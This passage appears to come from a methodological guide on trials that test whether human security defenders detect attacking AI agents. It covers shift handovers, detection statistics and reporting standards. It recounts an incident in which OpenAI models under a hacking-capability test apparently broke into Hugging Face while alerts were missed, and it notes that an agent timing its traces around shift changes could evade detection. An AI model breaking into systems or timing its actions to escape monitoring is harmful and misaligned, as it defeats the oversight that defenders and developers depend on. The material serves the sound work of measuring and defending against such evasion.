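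It is unclear exactly when Hugging Face detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday 11 July, in the previous week. The detection delay could therefore be anything from a few hours to about two days.

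An AI system that sorts alerts first flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that responders may have been hard to reach at weekends, although the company doesn't say so.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity. On-call staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Another alert followed on 5 July, and staff took the affected system offline. The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came on 19 July, and staff made the connection the next day.

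All three alerts fell on a weekend. With so few dates this could easily be chance, and OpenAI does not blame tiredness or thin staffing in its account. The June alert is more useful because it shows how scoring can mislead. The tool flagged the activity and people investigated, so a trial would count it as caught, even though the test continued. A trial should record what defenders decided to do after each detection and the time of each decision, because a tired person may notice an attack just as well but be less willing to interrupt everyone's work over it.

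## Running a trial across a shift handover

When an attack run outlasts a shift, the agent faces a second team that knows only what the first team passed on and what it finds itself. The second team may lack some of the evidence the first team saw, but its members are rested and haven't yet dismissed any evidence. No published study seems to have measured whether the missing evidence or the fresh team affects intruder detection more, so organisers shouldn't assume that a handover lowers detection.

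### What passes between shifts

A shift in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's network, starts with a briefing. Filar, Seymour and Park (2017), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied several such teams for the security company Endgame. Incoming analysts learn which alerts and investigations are open, the ticket number of each (a ticket is the shared record of one case), who is working on it, and what needs attention. Outgoing analysts report what they handled, what they resolved and what is still open. Filar and colleagues put handover at 12.5% of an analyst's time, or an hour of an eight-hour shift. This is probably a rough estimate, as their other figures are 12.5%, 25% and 50%.

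*Passing the Baton* (Kent, Tuptuk and Becker, 2026) gives the most detailed account of handovers, based on interviews with six incident responders in four countries. Some teams keep the technical details in tickets and use the handover only to point to them. One team has 30 minutes to document and discuss its work. The software company GitLab, in *Handoffs and Continuity*, advises its on-call engineers to start their notes 30 minutes before the shift ends and then talk for 15 to 20 minutes.

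In a trial with a handover at 17:00, the outgoing defender might start her notes at 16:30. At 17:00 she goes through each open case with her replacement, who asks questions and repeats the main points back. He then accepts responsibility for each case, and she leaves at 17:20.

| What passes | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open alerts | Nobody has opened an alert from 16:35 | The newcomer sees it but not its link to earlier events |
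| Suspicions not yet written down | A receptionist's account has been logging in at odd times | The outgoing defender thinks it too minor to mention |
| Actions taken | She blocked a machine's traffic but didn't reset the user's password | The newcomer assumes she did both |
| Responsibility | Someone has to ask an administrator about a script | Each thinks the other will do it |

Suspicions are the easiest information to lose in a handover because they have no ticket. A handover template from the software company Thread lists them as "watch items", and for each one staff must write what would make it serious and what to do then. They must also record whether each containment step was done, and when. The template suits a trial because it turns a hunch into a record that organisers can check, though a vendor's template isn't evidence that the method works.

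Some centres avoid handing investigations to the next shift. *Ten Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center*, a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, warns that handing an incident to a new analyst every eight hours "isn't feasible", because analysts follow some threads for hours or days. For centres that pass work between time zones, it recommends that each incident keep the same owner throughout. That preserves what the owner knows, but if nobody else works on the case, an investigation that stops at 17:00 may wait 16 hours for its owner to return.

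### How a handover can lower or raise detection

The responders Kent and colleagues interviewed described several ways evidence gets lost. A note from 09:00 can be out of date by 09:30. Busy teams put off writing notes, and people forget to attach log files. Overworked analysts rush the handover because they want to go home, so fatigue late in the shift can affect the next team too. Long incidents make this worse, because after three days and three nights a newcomer would have six handover reports to read. One participant said people start to ignore the older ones.

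Defenders may also pay less attention to alerts while they talk through a handover. In the earlier queue example, 125 alerts arrive each hour, so about 62 are waiting after a 30-minute handover in which nobody opens any. A defender who takes 25 seconds per alert closes 144 an hour, only 19 more than arrive, and needs over three hours to clear the backlog.

Such a gap reduces detection most in short runs. With a detection hazard of 30% an hour, defenders catch 51% of two-hour runs, but only 41% if nobody watches for half an hour. For eight-hour runs, the same gap lowers the detection rate by about one percentage point. Organisers can avoid the gap by overlapping the shifts, as one of Kent's participants does, so that one person watches the queue while two others talk.

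A newcomer may also notice what a tired colleague dismissed, because he hasn't spent the afternoon closing harmless alerts. In Dutt and colleagues' simulation, closing such alerts made later threats harder to recognise. He may also need less evidence before reporting a threat, if defenders resemble the mammogram readers who became more cautious about reporting during a session.

The newcomer is probably more likely to use that advantage if he reads the recent alerts before the briefing. If the briefing starts with "those logins are only the backup job", he may accept the explanation and never look. Kent's participants wanted colleagues to explain why they had judged an alert harmless. These explanations are useful when the judgement is right, but they also pass on mistakes. Organisers could have the newcomer look at the data first, so that he forms his own view and still hears the explanation.

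Longer shifts mean fewer handovers. *Shift Operations & Handoff Standard*, a template that one person published online, compares three eight-hour shifts a day with two 12-hour shifts, and predicts that the longer shifts will lead to less information loss but more fatigue. It gives no measurements of either.

### Evidence from hospitals and control rooms

The strongest evidence on handovers comes from medicine. Starmer and colleagues introduced a structured handover called I-PASS in nine hospitals and reported the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Trainee doctors on children's wards learned to say how ill each patient was, summarise the case, list the actions needed, and explain what might happen next and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeated back the main points. The programme also included training, observation and feedback.

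The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from the six months before the programme and the six months after it. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Diagnostic errors, the kind most like missing an attack, fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100. Handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no control group of hospitals that carried on as before, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. The doctors who classified the errors didn't know which period each came from, which makes biased scoring less likely. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Because the programme combined several changes, the results don't show which one mattered.

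Handovers can improve without a measurable improvement in outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of nine quality measures had improved 18 months later, but readmission and complication rates didn't change significantly. These events are uncommon and have many causes, so the study may have been unable to detect a benefit. A trial that records only whether defenders completed a handover form could likewise show an improvement without any change in detection.

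Evidence from other control rooms is mostly descriptive. In a 2004 study that Kent and colleagues summarise, E. S. Patterson and colleagues observed handovers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, two Canadian nuclear power plants, and railway and ambulance dispatch centres. They identified 21 strategies, such as having incoming staff scan past data and check the system's current status, having outgoing staff oversee their replacements' work for a while, and delaying the transfer of responsibility when a process seems unstable. Organisations where mistakes can be serious evidently think them worthwhile, but Kent and colleagues report no test of whether the strategies reduce errors.

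Much of the advice on handovers for security teams borrows from other fields. In *Shift Happens* (2022), Kent and colleagues draw on healthcare, nuclear power, railways and the space shuttle, and suggest that a checklist could help standardise handovers in security operations centres. They also repeat a claim that miscommunication at handovers accounts for 80% of major medical errors. Even if that figure is right, it covers only errors that happened, so it doesn't show how many handovers go wrong.

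The benefit of a fixed order, a list of outstanding actions and repetition by the receiver probably transfers to network defence, because any team can forget a task or misunderstand a colleague. The size of the improvement doesn't transfer, because doctors discuss each patient on a list, whereas an intrusion that nobody has recognised isn't on any list. Intruders also try to make their activity look normal, which illnesses don't do. Even within medicine, *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats it as an open question how well the method lasts among experienced doctors.

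I-PASS also compared structured handovers with unstructured ones. It had no group in which the same doctor stayed on, so it can't show whether handing over is better or worse than continuing with a tired person.

### When recognition needs three weak clues

A hypothetical case shows how the two effects could balance. Suppose recognising an attack takes three weak clues: an unusual login, a new scheduled task and a large outgoing transfer. By 17:00 the outgoing defender has seen all three but hasn't connected them. If each clue independently has a 0.7 chance of reaching the newcomer, he receives all three with probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 and misses at least one about two times in three.

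That doesn't mean the handover cuts detection by two-thirds. The outgoing defender had every clue and still missed the attack, so she might go on missing it if she stayed. Suppose she would have a 30% chance of recognising it in the next two hours, while a rested newcomer with all three clues would have a 60% chance. Let r be the chance that the newcomer rechecks the logs and recovers whatever the briefing left out. His chance of catching the attack is then:

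P(caught) = 0.6 × [0.343 + 0.657r]

| Chance of a full recheck (r) | Newcomer has all three clues | Newcomer catches the attack | Outgoing defender would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 21% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 51% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 30% |

The handover lowers detection if the newcomer rechecks less than about 24% of the time and raises it if he rechecks more often. This threshold depends heavily on how well the outgoing defender would have done had she stayed. If she would have had a 45% chance of detection, he would need to recheck 62% of the time to match her. If she would have done as well as a rested newcomer, the handover could at best leave detection unchanged.

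A recheck may also be incomplete. If the newcomer always rechecks but finds each missing clue only half the time, each clue has a 0.85 chance of reaching him through either the handover or the recheck. He then has all three clues 61% of the time and catches 37% of attacks, which is still better than 30%.

The clues may not survive the handover independently. If software puts all three in one ticket because they involve the same machine, the outgoing shift passes on or loses all of them together. The chance that all three survive is then 0.7, and the newcomer catches 42% of attacks without any recheck. Grouping related alerts could therefore help as much as asking people to take better notes.

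The effect also depends on when the agent leaves its clues. If only one clue appears before the handover, the briefing passes it on 70% of the time, and if only two appear, it passes on both 49% of the time. Two equally stealthy agents could get different results because one leaves most of its clues before 17:00 and the other leaves most of them after.

### Where to place the runs

With a handover from 17:00 to 17:20, organisers could start two-hour runs at three points.

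| Start | Who can catch the run | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00, well before | The outgoing shift | Detection with no handover |
| 16:00, just before | Both shifts | The combined effect of lost clues, divided attention and new people |
| 17:30, just after | The incoming shift | Detection by rested people who may have inherited a backlog |

As with other start times, each agent should run equally often at each point, and some handovers should pass without an attack.

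These comparisons don't isolate the handover, because defenders are also three hours further into their shift in the 16:00 run than in the 13:00 run. A better test would vary the time of the handover. Suppose every team starts at 09:00 and faces a run from 15:00 to 17:00. Organisers draw lots each morning to decide whether the handover takes place at 16:00 or 18:00. If it is at 16:00, a new team takes over halfway through the run, and otherwise the same team carries on. The difference in detection is the overall effect of handing over at 16:00. Defenders have to know when they will finish, so those with the longer shift might pace themselves, which would slightly distort the comparison.

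On some days, the new team could take over with only the tickets and no briefing. If it catches as many runs as briefed teams do, either the briefings add little or the new team recovers the same information from the logs.

### Fixing the format and logging the clues

A trial that compares agents should use the same handover form throughout, because handovers vary a lot between people. One of Kent's participants described new analysts who report everything and others who leave out anything that turned out to be uninteresting. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance with the handover procedure from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

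A trial that models a specific organisation should use that organisation's own handover process and record each handover. Imposing a better process could make the organisation seem better at catching intruders than it is. Some teams may already have suitable records. For example, ServiceNow's *Configure Shift Handover* (2025) describes software in which an administrator sets a template and the person in charge of the shift uses it to create a handover record.

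Kent and colleagues drafted two forms that organisers could adapt. One is a 22-item checklist that only confirms people have covered each point. It is built on questions from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The other is a ten-part form that records the information itself, with sections for active incidents, actions taken, pending work, and the reasons for key decisions. Five of the six participants preferred the longer form, although several wanted it shortened. Nobody tested either form in a real handover.

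Both forms mainly cover incidents that someone has already recognised. An undetected attack run would appear, if at all, under pending analysis or general notes. Organisers should therefore add a space for watch items, listing the machine or account involved, the reason for suspicion and what to check next.

Organisers also need to log what happened to each clue. They could save a copy of the notes when the newcomer takes over, because later edits would hide what he knew at that point, and make an audio recording of the conversation. Someone outside the defending teams can then compare these with the attacker's activity log. Asking defenders about particular clues during the run would give the attack away. The log for an invented run from 16:00 to 18:00 might look like this:

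| Clue | Appeared | Outgoing defender | Handover | Incoming defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual login | 16:12 | Dismissed it at 16:20 | Not mentioned | Found it in the logs at 17:40 |
| New scheduled task | 16:31 | Opened it but left it undecided | Listed as a watch item | Opened it at 17:25 |
| Large transfer | 17:34 | – | – | Opened it at 17:36 and escalated at 17:48 |

Here one clue was passed on in the briefing, a recheck recovered another, and the third was new. Without the log, organisers might credit the detection entirely to the newcomer's alertness.

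With enough runs, organisers can replace the invented 0.7 with a measured survival rate. Twenty runs with two clues each before the handover would give 40 clues. If 70% survived, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, or more if clues from the same run tend to get lost together.

### Which shift gets the credit

For the main result, a run counts as caught whichever shift reports it. Organisers who also want to compare the shifts have to decide in advance how to credit a detection that drew on work from both.

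A workable rule is to credit each detection to the shift responsible for monitoring at the time someone escalates the attack, and to record separately where each clue came from. In the example above, the incoming shift gets credit for the detection at 17:48, and the outgoing shift is logged as the source of a clue. The 20-minute overlap between shifts should count as a separate period, because two people may recognise an attack together while discussing it.

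The rule also needs to cover ambiguous cases. If the outgoing defender escalates at 16:55 and a manager approves the response at 17:30, the outgoing shift gets credit for the detection. If she only writes "odd logins, probably nothing" in the notes, that doesn't count as a detection, because otherwise a defender could get credit for every run by listing everything unusual. If she calls from home at 17:40 to suggest checking a server and the incoming defender then escalates, the incoming shift gets the credit, with a note of the call.

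Each shift's detection rate should count only the runs that were still undetected when that shift's period began. Suppose 40 runs cross a handover. The outgoing shift catches 10, nobody reports any during the overlap, and the incoming shift catches 12 of the remaining 30. The outgoing shift's rate is 25% and the incoming shift's is 40%. Dividing the incoming shift's 12 detections by all 40 runs would understate its rate as 30%.

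Even the correct rates don't show that the newcomers were more alert. The agent had left more traces by the time they took over, although the earlier shift had already caught the easiest runs. The newcomers might also have had longer to find the attack. Organisers should record how long each shift faced each run, and write down the crediting rules before the first run starts.

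## Analysing whether timing changed detection

After the runs, organisers have a start and end time for each one, and a detection time for those that a defender reported. The simplest analysis compares the share of early runs that defenders caught with the share of late runs, ignoring the detection times.

### What a caught-or-missed score leaves out

Suppose defenders face four three-hour runs in the morning and four in the afternoon, and detect the attack in two runs of each session. In the morning they report the attacks after 0.5 and 2 hours, and in the afternoon after 2.5 and 2.9 hours. The detection rate is 50% in both sessions, although the afternoon attackers worked unnoticed for much longer.

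The medical statistics article *Hazard ratio* gives a more extreme example, a cancer trial in which every patient died within three years. All the patients on the standard treatment died in the first year, compared with 20–25% of those on the new one. Counting deaths at three years would show no difference between the treatments.

Averaging the detection times doesn't solve the problem, because undetected runs have no detection time. The morning average of 1.25 hours leaves out the two runs that went undetected for their full three hours. Statisticians call such runs censored, meaning that the detection time is known only to be longer than three hours. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains how to use censored data, with a lung cancer trial as an example. In that trial, 81% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy.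 The median times to relapse were 232 and 402 days, so the percentages understate the benefit of adding chemotherapy.

The detection hazard uses both kinds of run. If it is constant, organisers can estimate it by dividing the number of detections by the total hours that runs spent uncaught. That gives 2/8.5 = 0.24 per hour in the morning and 2/11.4 = 0.18 in the afternoon. An undetected run adds three hours to the total but no detection. (Eight runs are far too few for this difference to mean anything.)

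A single average can also hide changes during a session. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), people defended a small simulated network against an automated attacker, and the researchers looked for patterns that the average score over 40 rounds would hide, such as avoiding a choice after it had failed. To show how detection develops, organisers can plot the share of runs in which the attacker is still undetected at each moment. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses this kind of plot for simulated attacks, but measures the time until the attacker first does damage.

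As Clark and colleagues explain, the standard methods work only if the end of observation is unrelated to when the event would have happened. A run that stops after a fixed three hours meets this condition, but one that stops because the agent has noticed a defender investigating it does not, since that defender was probably about to report the agent. Treating such a run as an ordinary undetected one would make the agent look stealthier than it is. Organisers can avoid this by letting defenders keep looking until the scheduled end, even if the agent has quit.

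### A model of the detection hazard

Organisers need to separate the effect of timing from everything else that affects detection. A suitable model is:

log hazard = baseline + effect of hours on shift + effect of handover + effect of AI model + a term for each defender or team

*Survival Analysis Part II* (Bradburn, Clark and colleagues, 2003) describes the Cox model, the most widely used model of this type, as essentially a linear regression of the logarithm of the hazard. Effects that add on the log scale therefore multiply the hazard itself. The values below are invented.

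| Part of the model | What it describes | Value | Multiplies the hazard by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Model A, start of shift, no handover, average team | log 0.30 = −1.20 | – |
| Hours on shift | Each additional hour | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Handover | The team inherited the run from another shift | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| AI model | Model B instead of A | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| Team | This team compared with the average one | +0.15 | 1.16 |

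If this team faces model B four hours into its shift, with no handover, the log hazard is −1.20 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.15 = −1.75, so the hazard is about 0.17 per hour.

The baseline can change with the time since the run began, because an agent may be quiet while it explores and noisy when it copies files. The defender's hours on shift are a separate measure of time. Organisers should enter the actual number of hours instead of sorting runs into "early" and "late". *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* equates splitting a continuous measure in two with losing a third of the data. Organisers should also check whether a straight line fits, since sleepiness on a night shift doesn't rise steadily.

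The model assumes that switching from A to B multiplies the hazard by the same amount throughout a run. If A is noisiest in the first hour and B in the third, that assumption fails, and a single ratio would describe neither period well. Organisers could then estimate the effect separately for the first hour and the rest of the run.

The team term is needed because runs against the same team tend to have similar outcomes. *Performance evaluation of survival regression models* compares this dependence to infections in one dental patient's teeth, which are related even though two patients may be independent. Statisticians often give each group a hidden multiplier, called a frailty, that multiplies the hazard of everything in the group.

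Hours on shift increase during a run, and a handover resets them. Organisers can allow for this by giving each hour of a run its own row. *Geographic remoteness, area-level socioeconomic disadvantage and inequalities in colorectal cancer survival* uses the same layout for cancer patients, with one row per year. The rows below describe a run that starts at 15:00 and includes a handover at 17:00.

| Interval | Team | Hours on shift at start | Inherited run | Caught |
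|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00–16:00 | Outgoing | 6 | No | 0 |
| 16:00–17:00 | Outgoing | 7 | No | 0 |
| 17:00–18:00 | Incoming | 0 | Yes | 1 |

The incoming team is both rested and new to the attack, so we can't separate the two effects using these rows alone. The trial also needs runs that begin at the start of a shift, when the team is rested but has not taken over work from a previous shift.

### Changes within a defender and differences between defenders

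The effect of hours on shift should describe how a defender changes during the shift, but a simple analysis can confuse that change with differences between defenders. In the invented figures below, each defender's hazard of detecting an attack falls by about 10% an hour.

| Defender | Hours on shift | Hazard per hour | Average hours on shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 and 3 | 0.20 and 0.16 | 2 |
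| Expert | 5 and 7 | 0.40 and 0.33 | 6 |

If an analyst combines all four results, detection appears to improve later in the shift, because the expert happened to face the later runs.

The solution is to split hours on shift into the defender's average and the current hour's difference from that average. The expert's two runs then have differences of −1 and +1, as do the novice's, and the coefficient for these differences estimates the decline within a person. *The Association Between Longitudinal Changes in Body Mass Index* uses this method to study children's weight and screen time. A random term for team or defender isn't enough on its own, because the estimate would still mix differences between defenders with changes within each defender.

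Within-person and between-person associations can have opposite signs. In *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, people tended to report more loss of interest when they used fewer apps than was usual for them. Across people, the association between the number of apps habitually used and loss of interest was slightly positive, though not statistically significant.

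With a balanced schedule, every team has the same average hours on shift, so differences between teams can't be mistaken for an effect of hours on shift. Differences between members of the same team can still be mistaken for one if the more experienced members tend to be on watch late.

The hazard can also appear to fall during a run even when nobody is getting tired. *A tutorial on frailty models* explains that unobserved differences affect which cases remain. Suppose half of an agent's runs are noisy, with a constant hazard of 0.60, and half are quiet, with a constant hazard of 0.10. The average hazard among undetected runs starts at 0.35 and falls to 0.19 after three hours, because defenders have by then caught most of the noisy ones. Organisers should therefore compare the second hour of an early run with the second hour of a late one, rather than with the first hour of the same run.

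### How many runs it takes

Suppose the hazard is 0.30 per hour throughout every early run and 0.20 throughout every late one. Earlier examples applied the hazard once an hour, but here it acts continuously on the runs that are still uncaught:

share caught = 1 − e^(−hazard × hours)

For three-hour runs, this gives 59% caught early and 45% caught late. The formula used earlier for probe counts also gives the number of runs needed in each condition for an 80% chance of finding this difference at the 5% level:

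n = 7.84 × (0.593 × 0.407 + 0.451 × 0.549) / 0.142² ≈ 190

The trial would need 380 runs, or up to 1,140 hours of attacks. Analysing detection times, rather than only whether each run was detected, would reduce the number only slightly, from 190 to about 185 runs per condition, because almost half of the runs end undetected. The reduction grows as defenders detect more runs. If runs lasted six hours with the same hazards, the trial would need about 125 runs per condition with detection times and 148 without them.

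These figures assume that all runs are independent. For trials that assign whole groups to one condition, Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, multiply the required number by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per team and ρ is the within-team correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between teams. With six runs per team and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 and the trial needs about 285 runs per condition, or 96 teams in total. At that correlation, the standard deviation of teams' true catch rates is about 16 percentage points. The value of 0.1 is an assumption. The intensive care data that Arnup and colleagues analysed had lower correlations (0.010 for deaths and 0.038 for length of stay).

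The 50% increase applies only if each team faces all its runs at one time of day. If every team faces three early runs and three late ones, organisers can compare each team's early results with its own late results. The multiplier then becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη, where m is now the number of runs per team at each time (three) and η is the correlation between a team's early and late runs.

| Correlation between early and late runs (η) | Multiplier | Runs per condition |
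|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | about 170 |
| 0.08 | 0.96 | about 180 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | about 200 |
| 0 | 1.20 | about 230 |

The correlation η will be lower if some teams tire much more than others. Arnup and colleagues cite suggestions for setting it to 0.5 or 0.8 times ρ when there is no better estimate. Their formulas also add a correction for small numbers of teams, which comes to 12 runs in total for either design here. *The use of the cluster randomized crossover design in clinical trials* warns that ignoring clusters in the analysis can make results look more precise than they are. Such mistakes are common. In a review cited by Arnup and colleagues, only 10% of analyses handled both the grouping and the crossover properly.

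*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise the number of runs needed from 190 to about 320. The guidelines cover trials that give only some people access to AI, so they apply to attack trials only by analogy, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants. Showing that timing affects one AI model's detection 14 points more than another's would therefore take around 1,500 runs.

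### What a dozen runs can show

With six early and six late runs, an exact test reaches the 5% level only if the results are extremely lopsided, such as when defenders catch all six early runs and at most one late run. If the true detection rates are 59% for early runs and 45% for late runs, the chance of a significant result showing lower detection in late runs is about 1%, and the chance that defenders catch at least as many late runs as early ones is about 41%.

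A trial of this size can't establish a timing effect of 14 points, and failing to find one isn't evidence that timing has no such effect. Suppose defenders catch four of six early runs and three of six late ones. Detection falls by 17 points, but an approximate 95% interval extends from a 72-point decline to a 38-point improvement. To show that timing makes no more than a 14-point difference, organisers would need about 210 runs per condition, even if the true difference were zero.

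Balancing the schedule is still worthwhile in a small trial. The estimate from a dozen runs will be very imprecise, but it won't be biased in favour of the model that attacks later.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that small studies of how AI helps people should describe how it changes their behaviour rather than aim for statistical power, partly because nobody currently uses such studies to make a single yes-or-no decision. That approach suits a dozen attack runs. Organisers could learn whether defenders late in the exercise never opened the relevant alert or opened it and dismissed it, which would suggest different remedies. But the argument doesn't justify concluding that an agent evades human defenders, especially if a company might use that conclusion to decide whether to release a model.

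### What to disclose

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used reporting standard for medical trials, includes the principle that "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Reporting rules for AI evaluations are less settled. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, offers only preliminary guidance on human studies. The table adapts these standards to attack trials.

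| What to disclose | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each run, and why it ended | One model always attacked late, or the agent quit when someone became suspicious |
| Each defender's hours on shift, time on task and time awake | The defenders were unusually fresh or tired |
| Times of breaks and handovers | Nobody was watching for part of a run |
| Number of teams, and runs per team | All the runs were against one weak team |
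| Time and trigger of each detection | Software made the detection, not a person |
| What defenders knew about the test | They were expecting an attack |
| Every excluded run, with the reason | Organisers dropped runs that defenders caught |
| The planned analysis, and when organisers registered it | They chose the most striking of several results |

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* also recommends stating whether the same people took part in each period. This matters for attack trials because only repeated measurements of the same defenders can show a change within a person. *Synthetic APTs* records what triggered each detection, such as a known attack pattern or an unusual login.

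Excluding runs can change a result substantially. Suppose defenders catch 16 of 40 runs, and organisers then drop six of the caught runs on the grounds that the agent malfunctioned. The share of runs that evaded detection rises from 60% to 71%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends setting exclusion rules in advance and reporting the results with and without the excluded cases.

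Organisers should name one main outcome in advance, such as the hazard ratio for each additional hour on shift. They should also state how many runs the trial will include and how the analysis will treat handovers, including the rule for crediting detections. They can still look for other patterns afterwards if they label them as exploratory.

### Reading a claim that an AI evaded human defenders

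Suppose a company announces that its agent evaded human defenders in 9 of 12 three-hour runs, without giving start times or saying how many teams took part. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the evasion rate would be about 47% to 91%. If only one or two teams took part, the rate against other teams would be even less certain.

The runs' start times are missing. Defenders caught 25% of the three-hour runs, which implies a detection hazard of about 0.10 per hour. If all the runs were late, and fresh defenders would have had a hazard 1.5 times as high, fresh defenders would have caught 35%, lowering the evasion rate from 75% to 65%. A timing effect of this size would weaken the claim but not overturn it, and it is smaller than the uncertainty from having only 12 runs. Missing information about who the defenders were, how many alerts they had to handle and whether anyone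 was at the screen could matter more.

A claim that one agent is stealthier than another depends much more on timing. If the company says B evaded defenders in 55% of runs and A in 41%, the timing effect in the earlier example could explain the whole gap. Without start times, the ranking is unproven, even with hundreds of runs.

If defenders catch none of 12 runs and the runs are independent, the result is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with defenders catching up to 22% of such attacks.

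A study's published limitations can rule out some claims. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* acknowledges that it lacked authentic defensive conditions and that its samples were too small for adequately powered hypothesis tests. The study compares how well agents and people find weaknesses in a live network, so it is not evidence that AI agents evade human defenders.
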